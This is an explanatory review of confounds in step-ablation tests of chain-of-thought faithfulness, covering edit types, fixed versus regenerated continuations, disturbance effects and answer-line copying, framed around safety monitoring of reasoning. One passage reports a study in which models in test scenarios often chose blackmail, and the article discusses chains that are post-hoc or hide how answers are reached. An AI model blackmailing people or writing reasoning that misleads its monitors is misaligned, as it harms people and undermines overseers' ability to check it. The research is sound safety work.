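# Confounds in step-ablation tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness

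## What a step-ablation test does and what it is meant to show

A step-ablation test is meant to show whether a large language model relies on a particular step of the reasoning it writes out before answering. An experimenter deletes or alters that step, gives the edited reasoning back to the model and checks whether the answer changes. People usually take a changed answer as proof that the model relied on the step, and an unchanged answer as a sign that it did not. Either reading can be wrong, because an edit changes more about the text than the experimenter intended.

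Researchers call the reasoning text a chain of thought, or chain for short. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer", and describes how sufficiently large models produce one after seeing a few worked examples. A step is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Developers train newer systems, called reasoning models, to reason at length before they answer, so these models need no worked examples. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) says they "show their working", and calls this a boon for safety researchers.

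People test chains of thought mainly for safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend research into automated monitors that read a model's chain and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. They give two reasons why this could work. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down, because the transformer architecture behind nearly all leading models offers no other working memory for a long series of dependent computations. On easier tasks, the model may still tend to write its reasoning down, though that tendency can disappear. They also suggest perturbing the chain and checking whether the output changes, as one measure of whether the text matters. They say that if the output rarely changes, the chain could be more confabulated or performative.

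The stakes have risen since. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It also predicts, from two admittedly imperfect proxies, that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they grow more intelligent. One proxy is how well a model does without a chain. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning relies less on its chain, so a monitor that reads the chain may learn little about how the model reached its answer.

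### Faithfulness and causal reliance

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. The idea of faithfulness predates chains of thought. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) starts from the intuition that an interpretation should reflect the model's true reasoning process, then raises the question of what that process is and how to compare two such processes. Faithfulness also differs from plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that shaped the output. Researchers cannot observe those computations directly, so they use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

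Step ablation is one of the proxies for faithfulness. It is meant to test causal reliance, meaning that the answer depends on what the step says and not merely on the text being undisturbed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which a prompt can influence an answer, one through the chain and one that bypasses it. On that account, a chain is necessary if perturbing it changes the answer, which has to be established by intervening because reading transcripts cannot show it.

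Reliance is a narrower property than faithfulness. A model could use every step it writes and still leave out something that influenced its answer, such as a hint in the question. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests do not measure faithfulness, because they check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and do not examine its weights and circuits. This is a fair objection to labelling the results "faithfulness". It has less force against claims about reliance, which concern how the answer responds to the text. An experiment that edits the text can in principle settle those claims, provided that the edit changes the step's content and little else.

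### Five edits to one chain

Suppose an experimenter asks a model, "A shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pens and 15 pens are returned. How many stay sold?" The model writes three steps: "12 x 8 = 96", "96 - 15 = 81" and "The answer is 81". The last step is the answer line, the sentence in the chain that states the final answer. The experimenter wants to know whether the model relies on the multiplication.

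| Edit | Chain that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 96 - 15 = 81. The answer is 81. |
| Corruption | 12 x 8 = 86. 96 - 15 = 81. The answer is 81. |
| Truncation after the first step | 12 x 8 = 96. |
| Filler | ... 96 - 15 = 81. The answer is 81. |
| Paraphrase | Twelve boxes of eight pens make 96 pens. 96 - 15 = 81. The answer is 81. |

Deletion removes the multiplication, so the chain opens with an unexplained 96. Corruption preserves the chain's length and appearance but introduces a contradiction, since the first line now ends in 86 and the second begins with 96. Filler replaces the step with text that carries no information. Truncation keeps the multiplication and cuts everything after it, including the answer line, so it tests whether the later steps still affect the answer.

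Experimenters use paraphrase as a control edit, which changes the wording of a step but keeps the content being tested. A model that relies on the meaning of its steps should still answer 81 after the rewording. The target edit removes or alters the step under test.

An experimenter can apply most of these edits to a single step or to the whole chain. Editing the whole chain can reveal whether it carries the answer, but, as *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) observes, it does not directly show how a model's dependence is spread among the steps. If the model fails on the pen question once dots have replaced all three lines, it needed something in them, but the failure does not show which line.

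### Keeping the rest of the chain or letting the model write on

Published tests handle the steps after a changed step in one of two ways, and a reader who confuses the two will misjudge the results.

In a fixed-remainder design, the experimenter leaves all the other steps unchanged and immediately asks for the answer. In the corrupted chain in the table, for example, 86 is followed by 96 and then by 81 twice. This strongly favors the answer 81, even if the model would have used 86 when writing the second line itself. In a regenerated-remainder design, the experimenter cuts the chain off after the edited step and lets the model continue. Given only "12 x 8 = 86", it might write "86 - 15 = 71" and answer 71. It might also correct the error, writing that 12 x 8 is 96, and answer 81.

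Keeping the rest of the chain fixed measures only the step's direct effect on the answer, while regenerating the rest also includes its effect through later steps. A chain in which each step depends on the previous one can therefore score close to zero on the first measure and close to 100% on the second.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) remove one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and show the model everything else unchanged. They define step necessity as the share of removals that change the answer: Nec = (1/n) × the number of steps i for which y₋ᵢ ≠ y, where n is the number of steps, y is the original answer and y₋ᵢ is the answer without step i. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, they report a step necessity of 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

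In Basu and Chakraborty's most unusual case, Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems without a chain of thought and 96% with one, yet removing a step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. They call this "scaffolding" and conclude that the structure of the chain helps while the content of particular steps does not. The low rate could also result from the design of the test. If "12 x 8 = 96" is deleted from the pen chain, the next line still contains the 96, so the answer may not change even if the model depends heavily on the content of its chain.

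They also offer a proof that the necessity score equals an average causal effect. The proof assumes that the model answers deterministically and that removal is a valid intervention, meaning that "the model treats the reduced context as a genuine reasoning trace". Basu and Chakraborty name the second assumption as the key limitation, because a model that recognises an incomplete chain and compensates for it will bias the estimate. Their evidence against such compensation is that shuffling the sentences gives results consistent with deleting them. This is weak support, because a shuffled chain is also a damaged text, and the two tests could agree even if both are biased.

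*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of the regenerated design. The models track four letters through a series of swaps between numbered boxes and write down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaces one arrangement with a different valid one and has the model continue from the next step. Every consequence of the edit can be computed, so Xin can sort the runs into those that follow the edit, those that repair it by returning to the true sequence, those that go wrong in some other way, and those with malformed output.

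The sorting matters because checking only whether the answer changed would combine the first group with the third. In the pen example, a change to 71 is a flip to target because the corrupted step implies that answer, while a change to 64 shows only that something went wrong. Xin found that when capable models failed to follow an edit, they mostly produced another wrong sequence, and that no model repaired more than 6% of the edits. Repair may be much more common elsewhere, and it produces the opposite error, because the answer stays at 81 even though the model read the false step closely enough to correct it.

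*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) turns the same idea into a definition. Here e₁ is the question, e₂ is the intermediate result, f₂ is the correct last step, and f is the correct route from question to answer. When e₁ and e₂ do not match, a model that always answers f₂(e₂) does perfect stepwise reasoning, and a model that always answers f(e₁) skips the step. In the pens example, with 86 as the intermediate result, a stepwise model answers 71 and a skipping model answers 81. Both models take the 15 from the question, which the definition does not account for. These are the two extremes, and a real model may reason stepwise on some questions and skip the step on others.

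### The tests of Lanham and colleagues

The common tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). For the main experiments, the researchers used a 175-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant, and eight multiple-choice tasks ranging from school science to algebra and logic. They sampled 100 chains for each question and split each chain into sentences. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. The researchers then added a fixed request for the single most likely answer after each chain and recorded the probability the model gave each option.

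They used two of their tests to look for post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning that a model produces after its conclusion is settled. In the first, called early answering, they cut the chain off after zero sentences, then one, then two and so on, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the model gives the same answer wherever the chain is cut, the later sentences were not changing its answer.

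In the second test, adding mistakes, they had another model rewrite one sentence to include an error. They replaced the original sentence with the faulty one, dropped everything after it and let the model under test write the rest, so this is a regenerated-remainder design. They estimated that at least 80% of the mistakes were plausible. In one of their examples, the correct answer to an algebra question is 7.2%. The planted error leads the model to 6%, which is not among the options, and it picks 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The error contributed to the change in the answer, but the new answer is not the one that the error implies.

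Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the chain came before the cut or the mistake. Each test's score is the area over the curve, between the curve and the 100% line. They computed this area separately for each chain length, then averaged the results, weighting each length by how common it was.

Suppose that, for the pen chain, the model matches its full-chain answer 20% of the time with no steps, 30% with the first step, 95% with the first two and 100% with all three. The area under straight lines joining these points is about 0.62, so the score is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. A score of 0 would mean that truncation never changed the answer.

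| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. However, the model already gets 96% of ARC Easy right without a chain, so it has few answers left to change. Its low score there is equally consistent with a model that doesn't use its chain and with one that uses the chain but gives the same answer it would have given without it.

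The score also doesn't measure how much the chain helps. On LogiQA the chain adds only about one point of accuracy, yet the scores are the second highest of the eight. On HellaSwag it lowers accuracy by nearly five points, and the scores are still well above those for ARC Easy.

The score for added mistakes is higher than the score for early answering on all eight tasks. One likely reason is that a false sentence pushes the model towards a wrong answer, whereas a cut only removes help. Another is that the model samples the rest of the chain after the added mistake, and two chains sampled for the same question can end in different answers even without an added mistake. The scores do not separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of sampling.

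Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by a simpler measure, how often the answer differs with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion, which suggested that larger models rely less on what they write. Xin's box-swapping task showed the opposite trend. Qwen3 models followed the edited step 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% at 14 billion. Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. Without written steps, none of Xin's capable models did better than chance once a problem had four or more swaps, while the 175-billion-parameter model from 2023 could answer most school science questions unaided. It is hard to generalize from either trend without knowing whether the models needed the chain.

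Two further tests in the same paper used filler text to check whether a chain helps only by giving the model more computing time, and paraphrase to check whether it helps only by hiding information in its wording. Lanham and colleagues offered each of the four tests as a way to rule out one kind of failure and said that none was conclusive evidence of faithfulness. They wrote that reasoning that is not post-hoc can still be unfaithful, and that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to check the tests against.

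### From a changed answer to a used step

Lanham and colleagues concluded from a changed answer that the model is "likely not ignoring" its chain. Later work often draws a stronger conclusion about a single step. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions, replacing one reasoning step at a time with the placeholder "REDACTED". They deemed a step causal "if its removal changes the model's prediction", and about 10% of steps met this criterion. However, they describe putting the placeholder into the original question. A changed answer may then show that the model needed a fact about the patient, whether or not it used the reasoning step that repeated that fact.

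Step-ablation tests take a changed answer as evidence that the model used the edited step, but the answer could change for other reasons. The edited text may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the text the model was trained on or would write at that point, and the model may do worse on such text whatever the missing step said. If the edit contradicts the rest of the text, the model may simply be re-reading a transcript that no longer makes sense, as *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) suggests. A gap in the numbering or an unusual layout may disrupt the model even where the wording is harmless. The edit may have removed or altered the answer line, which the model would otherwise have copied without using the earlier steps. The answer may also have changed by chance, as it sometimes would on a second run with no edit.

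## How an edit can change the answer when the step's content did not matter

The side effects of an edit can make a model seem to rely on a step more or less than it does. If deleting "12 x 8 = 96" from the pen chain changes the answer from 81 to 64 only because the remaining text looks odd, the test overstates how much the model relied on that step. The test can also understate reliance, if a side effect keeps the answer at 81 even though the model did use the multiplication.

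### What else changes when a step changes

If an experimenter replaces the multiplication with a row of dots, the model may do the subtraction worse because chains rarely contain rows of dots. The test then overstates how much the model relies on the multiplication. Lanham and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this effect when they replaced whole chains with dots. On some tasks, including a set of elementary science questions, accuracy fell slightly as the number of dots increased, and they suggested that such sequences were outside the model's training distribution.

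Deleting a step can also make the remaining steps unclear. Suppose the second line of the pen chain read "Take the 15 returned pens from that total" instead of restating the 96. After the first line is deleted, "that total" refers to nothing, and the model may attach it to the wrong number. The model would not have written "that total" if it had never written the first line, so part of the error comes from the dangling phrase rather than the missing product. This makes the model appear to rely on the deleted step more than it does.

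The contradiction between 86 and 96 in the corrupted chain can make the model seem to rely on the edited step more or less than it does. The model may give a third answer, which looks like reliance, or follow the second line and answer 81, which hides any use it made of the first line.

An edit can also leave layout defects, such as a numbered list that starts at 2 or a placeholder that looks like the end of the reasoning. If these defects cause errors, the model will seem to rely on the removed step more than it does. How much they matter is uncertain. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shortened the chains of thought of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, either by deleting steps or by replacing each one with a placeholder. With 90% of the steps removed, accuracy was 68% after deletion and 70% with placeholders, a difference of only one problem out of 50.

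Li and colleagues also found that they could replace 80% of the steps with placeholders without losing accuracy, as long as they chose the steps the model had generated with the highest confidence. Replacing steps at random reduced accuracy sharply. Evidently, having many placeholders in the chain did not in itself affect that model's accuracy much. The comparison is not perfectly matched, though, because the high-confidence steps they replaced contained only about 40% of the text.

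Deleting a step also shortens the chain and moves everything after it closer to the question. A transformer's computation depends on each token's position, so this shift could inflate the measured reliance on the step or hide it. Length alone may matter little. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with dots, ranging in number from zero to the token count of the longest chain, and found no gain in accuracy.

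The position of the edit seems to matter more. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct chains from nine reasoning models, altered the text at one of five points, removed everything after the alteration, and had each model continue eight times. Alterations near the start tended to do more damage than later ones. An experimenter who deletes the first line of the pen chain and then the second is therefore varying the position of the edit as well as the content removed.

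### When the model starts again

The same experiment offers good evidence that a model can treat the damaged chain as unreliable and work the problem out again, which mostly hides any reliance on the altered step. When von Recum and colleagues replaced a step with an unrelated encyclopedia paragraph, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the passage was about slavery and the Civil War, and went back to the problem. In unaltered chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. That share rose sharply after most kinds of alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences.

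Most of the models still reached the right answer in a majority of their continuations on nearly every problem, often after writing much more. The encyclopedia text lengthened QwQ-32B's chains by 167%. Von Recum and colleagues had kept only problems that every model could solve, so a model that started again was likely to succeed whether or not it had been relying on the altered step. An experimenter who checked only the answers would therefore conclude that the altered steps were unimportant, even if the model had relied on them.

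By contrast, when another model paraphrased the chain up to the chosen point, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7%, and it stayed near 8% after the tested model took over. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration, even though the paraphrases were meant to preserve meaning and a manual check of 100 of them supported this. This comes close to showing directly that an edit can change answers without changing content. However, the expressions of doubt were arguably content themselves, since they prompt the model to check its work.

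Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that edits can hide a model's reliance on its chain in decisions as well as in calculations. They used scenarios in which models often resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences into the chain that might deter it. Some were off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. These sentences, whether handwritten or taken from other chains, barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, and the models often ignored or soon overwrote them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects. An experimenter who looked only at the off-policy edits would have underestimated how much the text of the chain affects the models' decisions.

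In a fixed-remainder test, the model cannot write "Wait" and start again. It can still ignore the chain and answer from the question. The answer then stays at 81 if the model can do the sum without the chain, and may change if it can't. The model can also copy the answer line, which is still there if the deletion was elsewhere in the chain.

### Separating content from disturbance

The natural response is to measure the disturbance and subtract it. Some notation shows what this requires. Let p be the chance that the model answers 81 from the unedited chain. Then consider three altered chains:

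- p(c) is the chance of 81 when the step's content is gone but the text is otherwise undisturbed.
- p(d) is the chance of 81 when the content is still there but the text is as disturbed as the target edit leaves it.
- p(cd) is the chance of 81 after the target edit, which removes the content and disturbs the text.

The content effect is C = p − p(c), and the disturbance effect is D = p − p(d). The observed change, p − p(cd), need not equal their sum, because a disturbance may do more or less harm once the content is gone. The interaction I is whatever is left over:

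p − p(cd) = C + D + I

A control edit keeps the content and causes some disturbance of its own, D′. Subtracting its effect from that of the target edit gives:

(C + D + I) − D′ = C + (D − D′) + I

This equals the content effect if the two edits disturb the model equally (D = D′) and there is no interaction (I = 0). Otherwise, it equals the content effect only when the two errors cancel. The invented cases below give the chance of answering 81 as a percentage and the two effects in percentage points.

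| Case | Unedited | Content gone, text undisturbed | Control edit | Target edit | True content effect | Estimate by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 100 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Control edit is too gentle | 100 | 70 | 98 | 60 | 30 | 38 |
| Model has two ways to get 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Model discards damaged chains | 100 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 0 |

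In the second case, the target edit causes a 10-point drop through disturbance alone, but the control edit causes only a 2-point drop, so subtracting the two means attributing the other 8 points to the step's content.

The third case is an interaction. The model can read 96 in the first line or work it out from the question, and the disturbance affects only its ability to work it out. Removing the 96 or adding the disturbance does no harm alone, but together they lower the score by 40 points, and the subtraction attributes all 40 to the content. An experimenter with only the control and target results could not distinguish this model from one whose content effect really was 40 points.

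In the last case, any visible damage makes the model ignore the chain and answer from the question alone, which it does correctly 80% of the time. Both edits therefore score 80%, and subtracting one score from the other gives zero. Yet if the text had looked normal, the model would have followed the incomplete chain and answered incorrectly half the time.

No simple edit produces the chain that p(c) describes, because removing a step's content nearly always leaves some trace in the text. The experimenter therefore can't measure p(c) directly and has to rely on the assumptions about D′ and I.

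Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make a similar distinction for a different kind of ablation, in which researchers overwrite the values that one component of a network computes. Overwriting deletes the component's information about the input, and it can also insert false or inconsistent information, an effect they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's output least. Every constant deletes all of the component's information about the input, so any additional harm from a different constant must come from spoofing.

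Researchers tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", replacing each component's value with the constant that did the least harm. For the median component, this did 11.1% of the harm done by replacing the value with zero and 33.0% of the harm done by replacing it with the component's average. Most of the harm measured by the usual ablations therefore came from the disturbance the replacement caused, rather than from losing the component's information. These figures concern a network's internal values and can't be applied to edited text, but a similar test for chains of thought could look for the uninformative replacement step that harms the answer least.

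Even a perfectly measured content effect can miss a step that the model used. Among its negative results, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes edits to single important steps after which the model could still recover the answer from other steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. A strong enough model gets the right answer every time it rewrites the chain from any given step, so no step changes its chance of success, though a different result at one of those steps might have led it to a wrong answer. In the notation above, C is zero in such cases because the model can reach the answer another way.

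### The same problem in feature importance

The worry about unfamiliar inputs comes from research on feature importance, the study of which pixels or words a classifier's prediction depends on. A common method is to remove some pixels or words and measure how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the altered images come from a different distribution than the training images. Accuracy might fall because the removed pixels were informative, or because the classifier had never seen images like these.

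Their remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An importance method ranks the pixels of every image, and the experimenter replaces the top-ranked ones with an average colour in both the training and the test images. The experimenter then trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered images and tests it. Since the new classifier has learned from images with missing pixels, a fall in its accuracy is better evidence that those pixels carried information.

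Hooker and colleagues trained a classifier that was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore need account for only about 13 of the 76 points the original classifier lost. Several popular methods for ranking pixels by importance seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they were no better than choosing pixels at random.

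Retraining has its own problems. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained classifier differs from the one that produced the importance rankings. It may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored. They also note that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, later found that blurring an importance map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the classifier. Blurred maps tend to remove whole patches, which destroys more of the image than removing scattered pixels. In a test on bird photographs, half the pixels were removed without reference to the classifier. A retrained classifier was 71% accurate when those pixels were chosen at random and 28% accurate when they formed a single block.

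Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examine this problem in text classifiers. They concede that when replacing words lowers a single trained model's confidence, there is "no ambiguity" about the cause. But they argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, while the model's output on inputs unlike that data depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting point of training.

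One example is a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, an experimenter replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the outputs. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a symbol that never appeared in its training data for the task.

Their remedy is to include damaged inputs in training from the beginning. Each batch also contains copies of its examples with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random and their original labels kept. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with words missing.

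Before this training, how words were removed mattered a great deal. On one dataset, setting a word's internal representation to zero left a model up to 10 points less accurate than replacing the word with a mask symbol, although both methods removed the same words. In the comparisons Hase and colleagues made after the new training, the differences between methods had almost disappeared.

Comprehensiveness, a standard importance measure, is how much a model's confidence drops when the experimenter removes the words that an explanation marks as important. It was also lower in models trained on damaged inputs, by up to 24 points for one way of finding explanations. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had been distorting the scores. That probably explains part of the difference, but the training may also have taught the models to depend less on any particular word.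 If so, part of the difference reflects a real change in what the models use.

### Why retraining is hard to apply to a chain

Unlike a photograph given to a classifier, a chain of thought is written by the model under test. Training the model on chains with missing steps may therefore change the chains it writes, and "12 x 8 = 96" may no longer appear in them. Li and colleagues trained models on chains with the dispensable steps removed, and the models learned to skip steps, using 35–57% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. That was their goal, but it would invalidate a test of whether a model relies on a step.

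The experimenter could instead keep the original chains and train the model only to answer from damaged copies of them. But to answer 81 without the first line, the model would have to learn to multiply unaided or to rely on the remaining lines. The training would reduce the reliance that the experiment is supposed to measure.

Cost and access also make retraining difficult. Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for every combination of dataset, importance method and share of pixels removed. Few experimenters could afford to train that many large reasoning models, and outsiders usually can't retrain commercial models from scratch.

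### Whether behaviour on odd text counts

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that unnatural inputs are not a problem. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, so to learn what one input does, an experimenter should change it without adjusting the others to match, even if the resulting combination never occurs in nature.

Their example is a function that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns x₁. In the data the two are always equal. The function never uses x₂, but a method that considers only natural combinations gives x₂ some of the credit, because anyone who knows x₂ also knows x₁. Only an unnatural input, in which the two differ, can show that x₂ is unused.

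The pen chain has the same structure. Its first two lines both contain 96, and they would normally agree in a chain the model wrote itself. An experimenter who works only with the text has to make them disagree to find out which one the model uses. Banning all off-distribution edits would therefore rule out some of the most informative tests.

Language models are also better prepared for flawed reasoning than an image classifier is for blanked-out pixels. People's writing contains mistakes and corrections, and developers train reasoning models on long chains in which the models sometimes make mistakes and backtrack. In unaltered chains, 15% of sentences express doubt, which suggests that backtracking is routine. But not every edit resembles the flaws in the training data. For example, a model seldom writes "that total" with no total before it. In one example from von Recum and colleagues,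 even a correct step written by another model led the reasoning model to write "Wait" before continuing.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) answers the causal argument by pointing out that a model has learned little about inputs it has never seen. Its predictions on those inputs may not help explain an ordinary case, but they still change the explanation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) demonstrates this with classifiers that are at least 99.5% accurate and indistinguishable on realistic data, but behave differently elsewhere. An importance score based on interventions gives them different explanations. Janzing and colleagues could fairly reply that these are different functions, but the added differences lie outside the realistic data, so they don't help explain why a classifier gave a particular realistic input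 its label.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right method depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which inputs the bank's model responds to, and scores based on interventions served that purpose better in their test. A biologist searching for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the world more than about the model, and for that purpose scores based on natural combinations recovered more of the true genes. Step-ablation tests are always about the model, so the choice of method for chains depends on which of two questions about the model's behaviour the test is meant to answer.

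If the question is how the model copes with damaged reasoning, the causal argument succeeds. Von Recum and colleagues had in mind cases such as a software tool that inserts faulty text into a chain. The experimenter then wants to study the damaged chain itself, so there is no disturbance to subtract. The same holds for a developer who plans to steer a model by editing its chain.

The other question is why the model answered 81 from the chain it actually wrote. The argument is not enough to answer this, because the experimenter is using the edited run as evidence about the original run, which works only to the extent that the model processes both chains in the same way. After the edit, the model may make a mistake because of a row of dots, or it may ignore the chain and redo the sum. It did neither when it first answered 81. The edit did cause the new answer, as Hase and colleagues would grant,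 but possibly through a process that played no part in producing the original answer.

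## Checking whether the chain is needed and where it states the answer

If a model can answer the pen question without a chain, the experimenter learns very little from seeing it answer 81 from a damaged chain. To check for this, the experimenter runs a question-only control, asking each question without a chain and comparing the model's accuracy to its accuracy with the intact chain.

Suppose a model gets 97% of a set of problems right with chains of thought and 6% without them. If accuracy stays at 97% after an edit to the chains, the model must still be getting the information it needs from what remains. But if the model gets 95% right without chains, the same result could also mean that it ignores them entirely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* predicts that chains are largely superfluous on easy datasets, and perhaps on those the model was trained on.

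The model may solve some problems without the chain even when its average accuracy without it is low, so it's better to apply the control to each problem separately and exclude the ones it solves. The experimenter also has to allow for guessing on multiple-choice questions, since a model guessing at random between two options is right about half the time.

A model that does well without a chain may still be influenced by one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two options each. One task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history. A chain barely helped on this task, where Gemma 2 9B scored 87.4% without one and 87.8% with one. Yet when Cox and colleagues planted a mistake in the chain that pointed to the opposite answer, every model switched its answer on more than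 half of the questions.

The question-only control therefore matters mostly for interpreting unchanged answers. A changed answer can still show that the text influenced the model, but when there are only two options, a model that follows the mistake can give the same answer as one that is confused by it.

### A faithfulness score that tracked accuracy

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, which treats giving the same answer with and without a chain as a sign of unfaithfulness. They tested three families of open models, now several generations old, and found similar trends under some conditions, with the larger Llama 2 models scoring as less faithful than the smaller ones.

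They also found that very weak models often gave the same answer twice only because they were biased toward a particular letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked the question again without a chain, and recorded how often the model chose the same letter as before. They then divided the original score by this rate. The weak models no longer looked especially unfaithful after the correction, and the score closely tracked accuracy. A linear fit explained 74% of the variation, up from 2.5%.

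The correction itself probably creates some of that relationship. An accurate model follows the right option to its new position, so with four options it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time. The correction divides its score by that fraction, which multiplies the score by about four. A model that always picks A picks the same letter every time, so its score stays the same.

More simply, the score should depend on accuracy because a model that is right both with and without a chain gives the same answer both times. If it is right on a share a of questions without a chain and b with one, its answers can differ on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of them. For Lanham and colleagues' model, this limit is 8% on ARC Easy, where it scored 96% both ways, but its scores on AQuA are too low to set a limit. Bentham and colleagues' warning against using the rate of changed answers to assess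 faithfulness is therefore sound, even if their correlation overstates the case for it.

### Corrupting the answer line

A chain can pass the question-only control and still produce misleading results because of where it states the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) argues that when tests on common mathematics datasets appear to show where the model calculates, they often show only which line states the answer. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

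Garcia used a fixed-remainder design on worked solutions from GSM8K that end with a sentence like "The answer is 81". Garcia split each solution into thirds and altered one third at a time by swapping arithmetic operators, adding one to the numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". Garcia then showed the model the whole chain and asked for the answer. In the pen chain, the last third is the answer line, which might become "The answer is 82".

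The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. The model solved only 6% of the problems without a chain.

| Chain | Unedited | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer line | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.210 |
| Without answer line | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.897 | 0.920 |

When Garcia removed the answer line, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered the score by only 4 points, and corrupting the middle third lowered it slightly more. The model probably copies its answer from the answer line when there is one, which would explain why only the last steps appear to matter in the first row.

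Garcia reports a 19-fold reduction in the accuracy drop, from 0.760 to 0.040, and says that both figures come from 300 matched problems. However, the accuracies behind the larger drop appear only for a set of 100. The p-value of 0.022 given with the ratio tests only whether the smaller drop differs from zero. The ratio itself is very imprecise, and could be anywhere from about 9 to about 100 based on the ends of the two 95% confidence intervals. The difference of 72 percentage points is a better summary of the result, and it is much too large to be due to chance.

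It is also unclear what the 3B model read in place of the answer line. Garcia describes the line as removed from the dataset, but one results table lists the run under a replacement sentence about verifying the computation, and another lists it under a neutral placeholder. The unedited accuracy of 0.960 is also unusually high compared with other runs without the answer line, where accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 depending on the problems and on what replaced the line.

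The last third may also have had little left to corrupt. Garcia required chains of at least four steps, so in the shortest ones the last third contains only one or two. If one of those was the answer line, and a sentence without numbers replaced it, the edit may have left most of the chain's arithmetic intact. The small drop would then be weak evidence about whether the model relies on late calculations.

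Corrupting an answer line also differs from deleting it, because the model may copy the false answer. In the table, removing the line lowered the score by about 1 point and corrupting the last third lowered it by 76, so most of the larger drop came from the false statement. An experimenter who deleted steps from the same chains would probably have found the last step less important.

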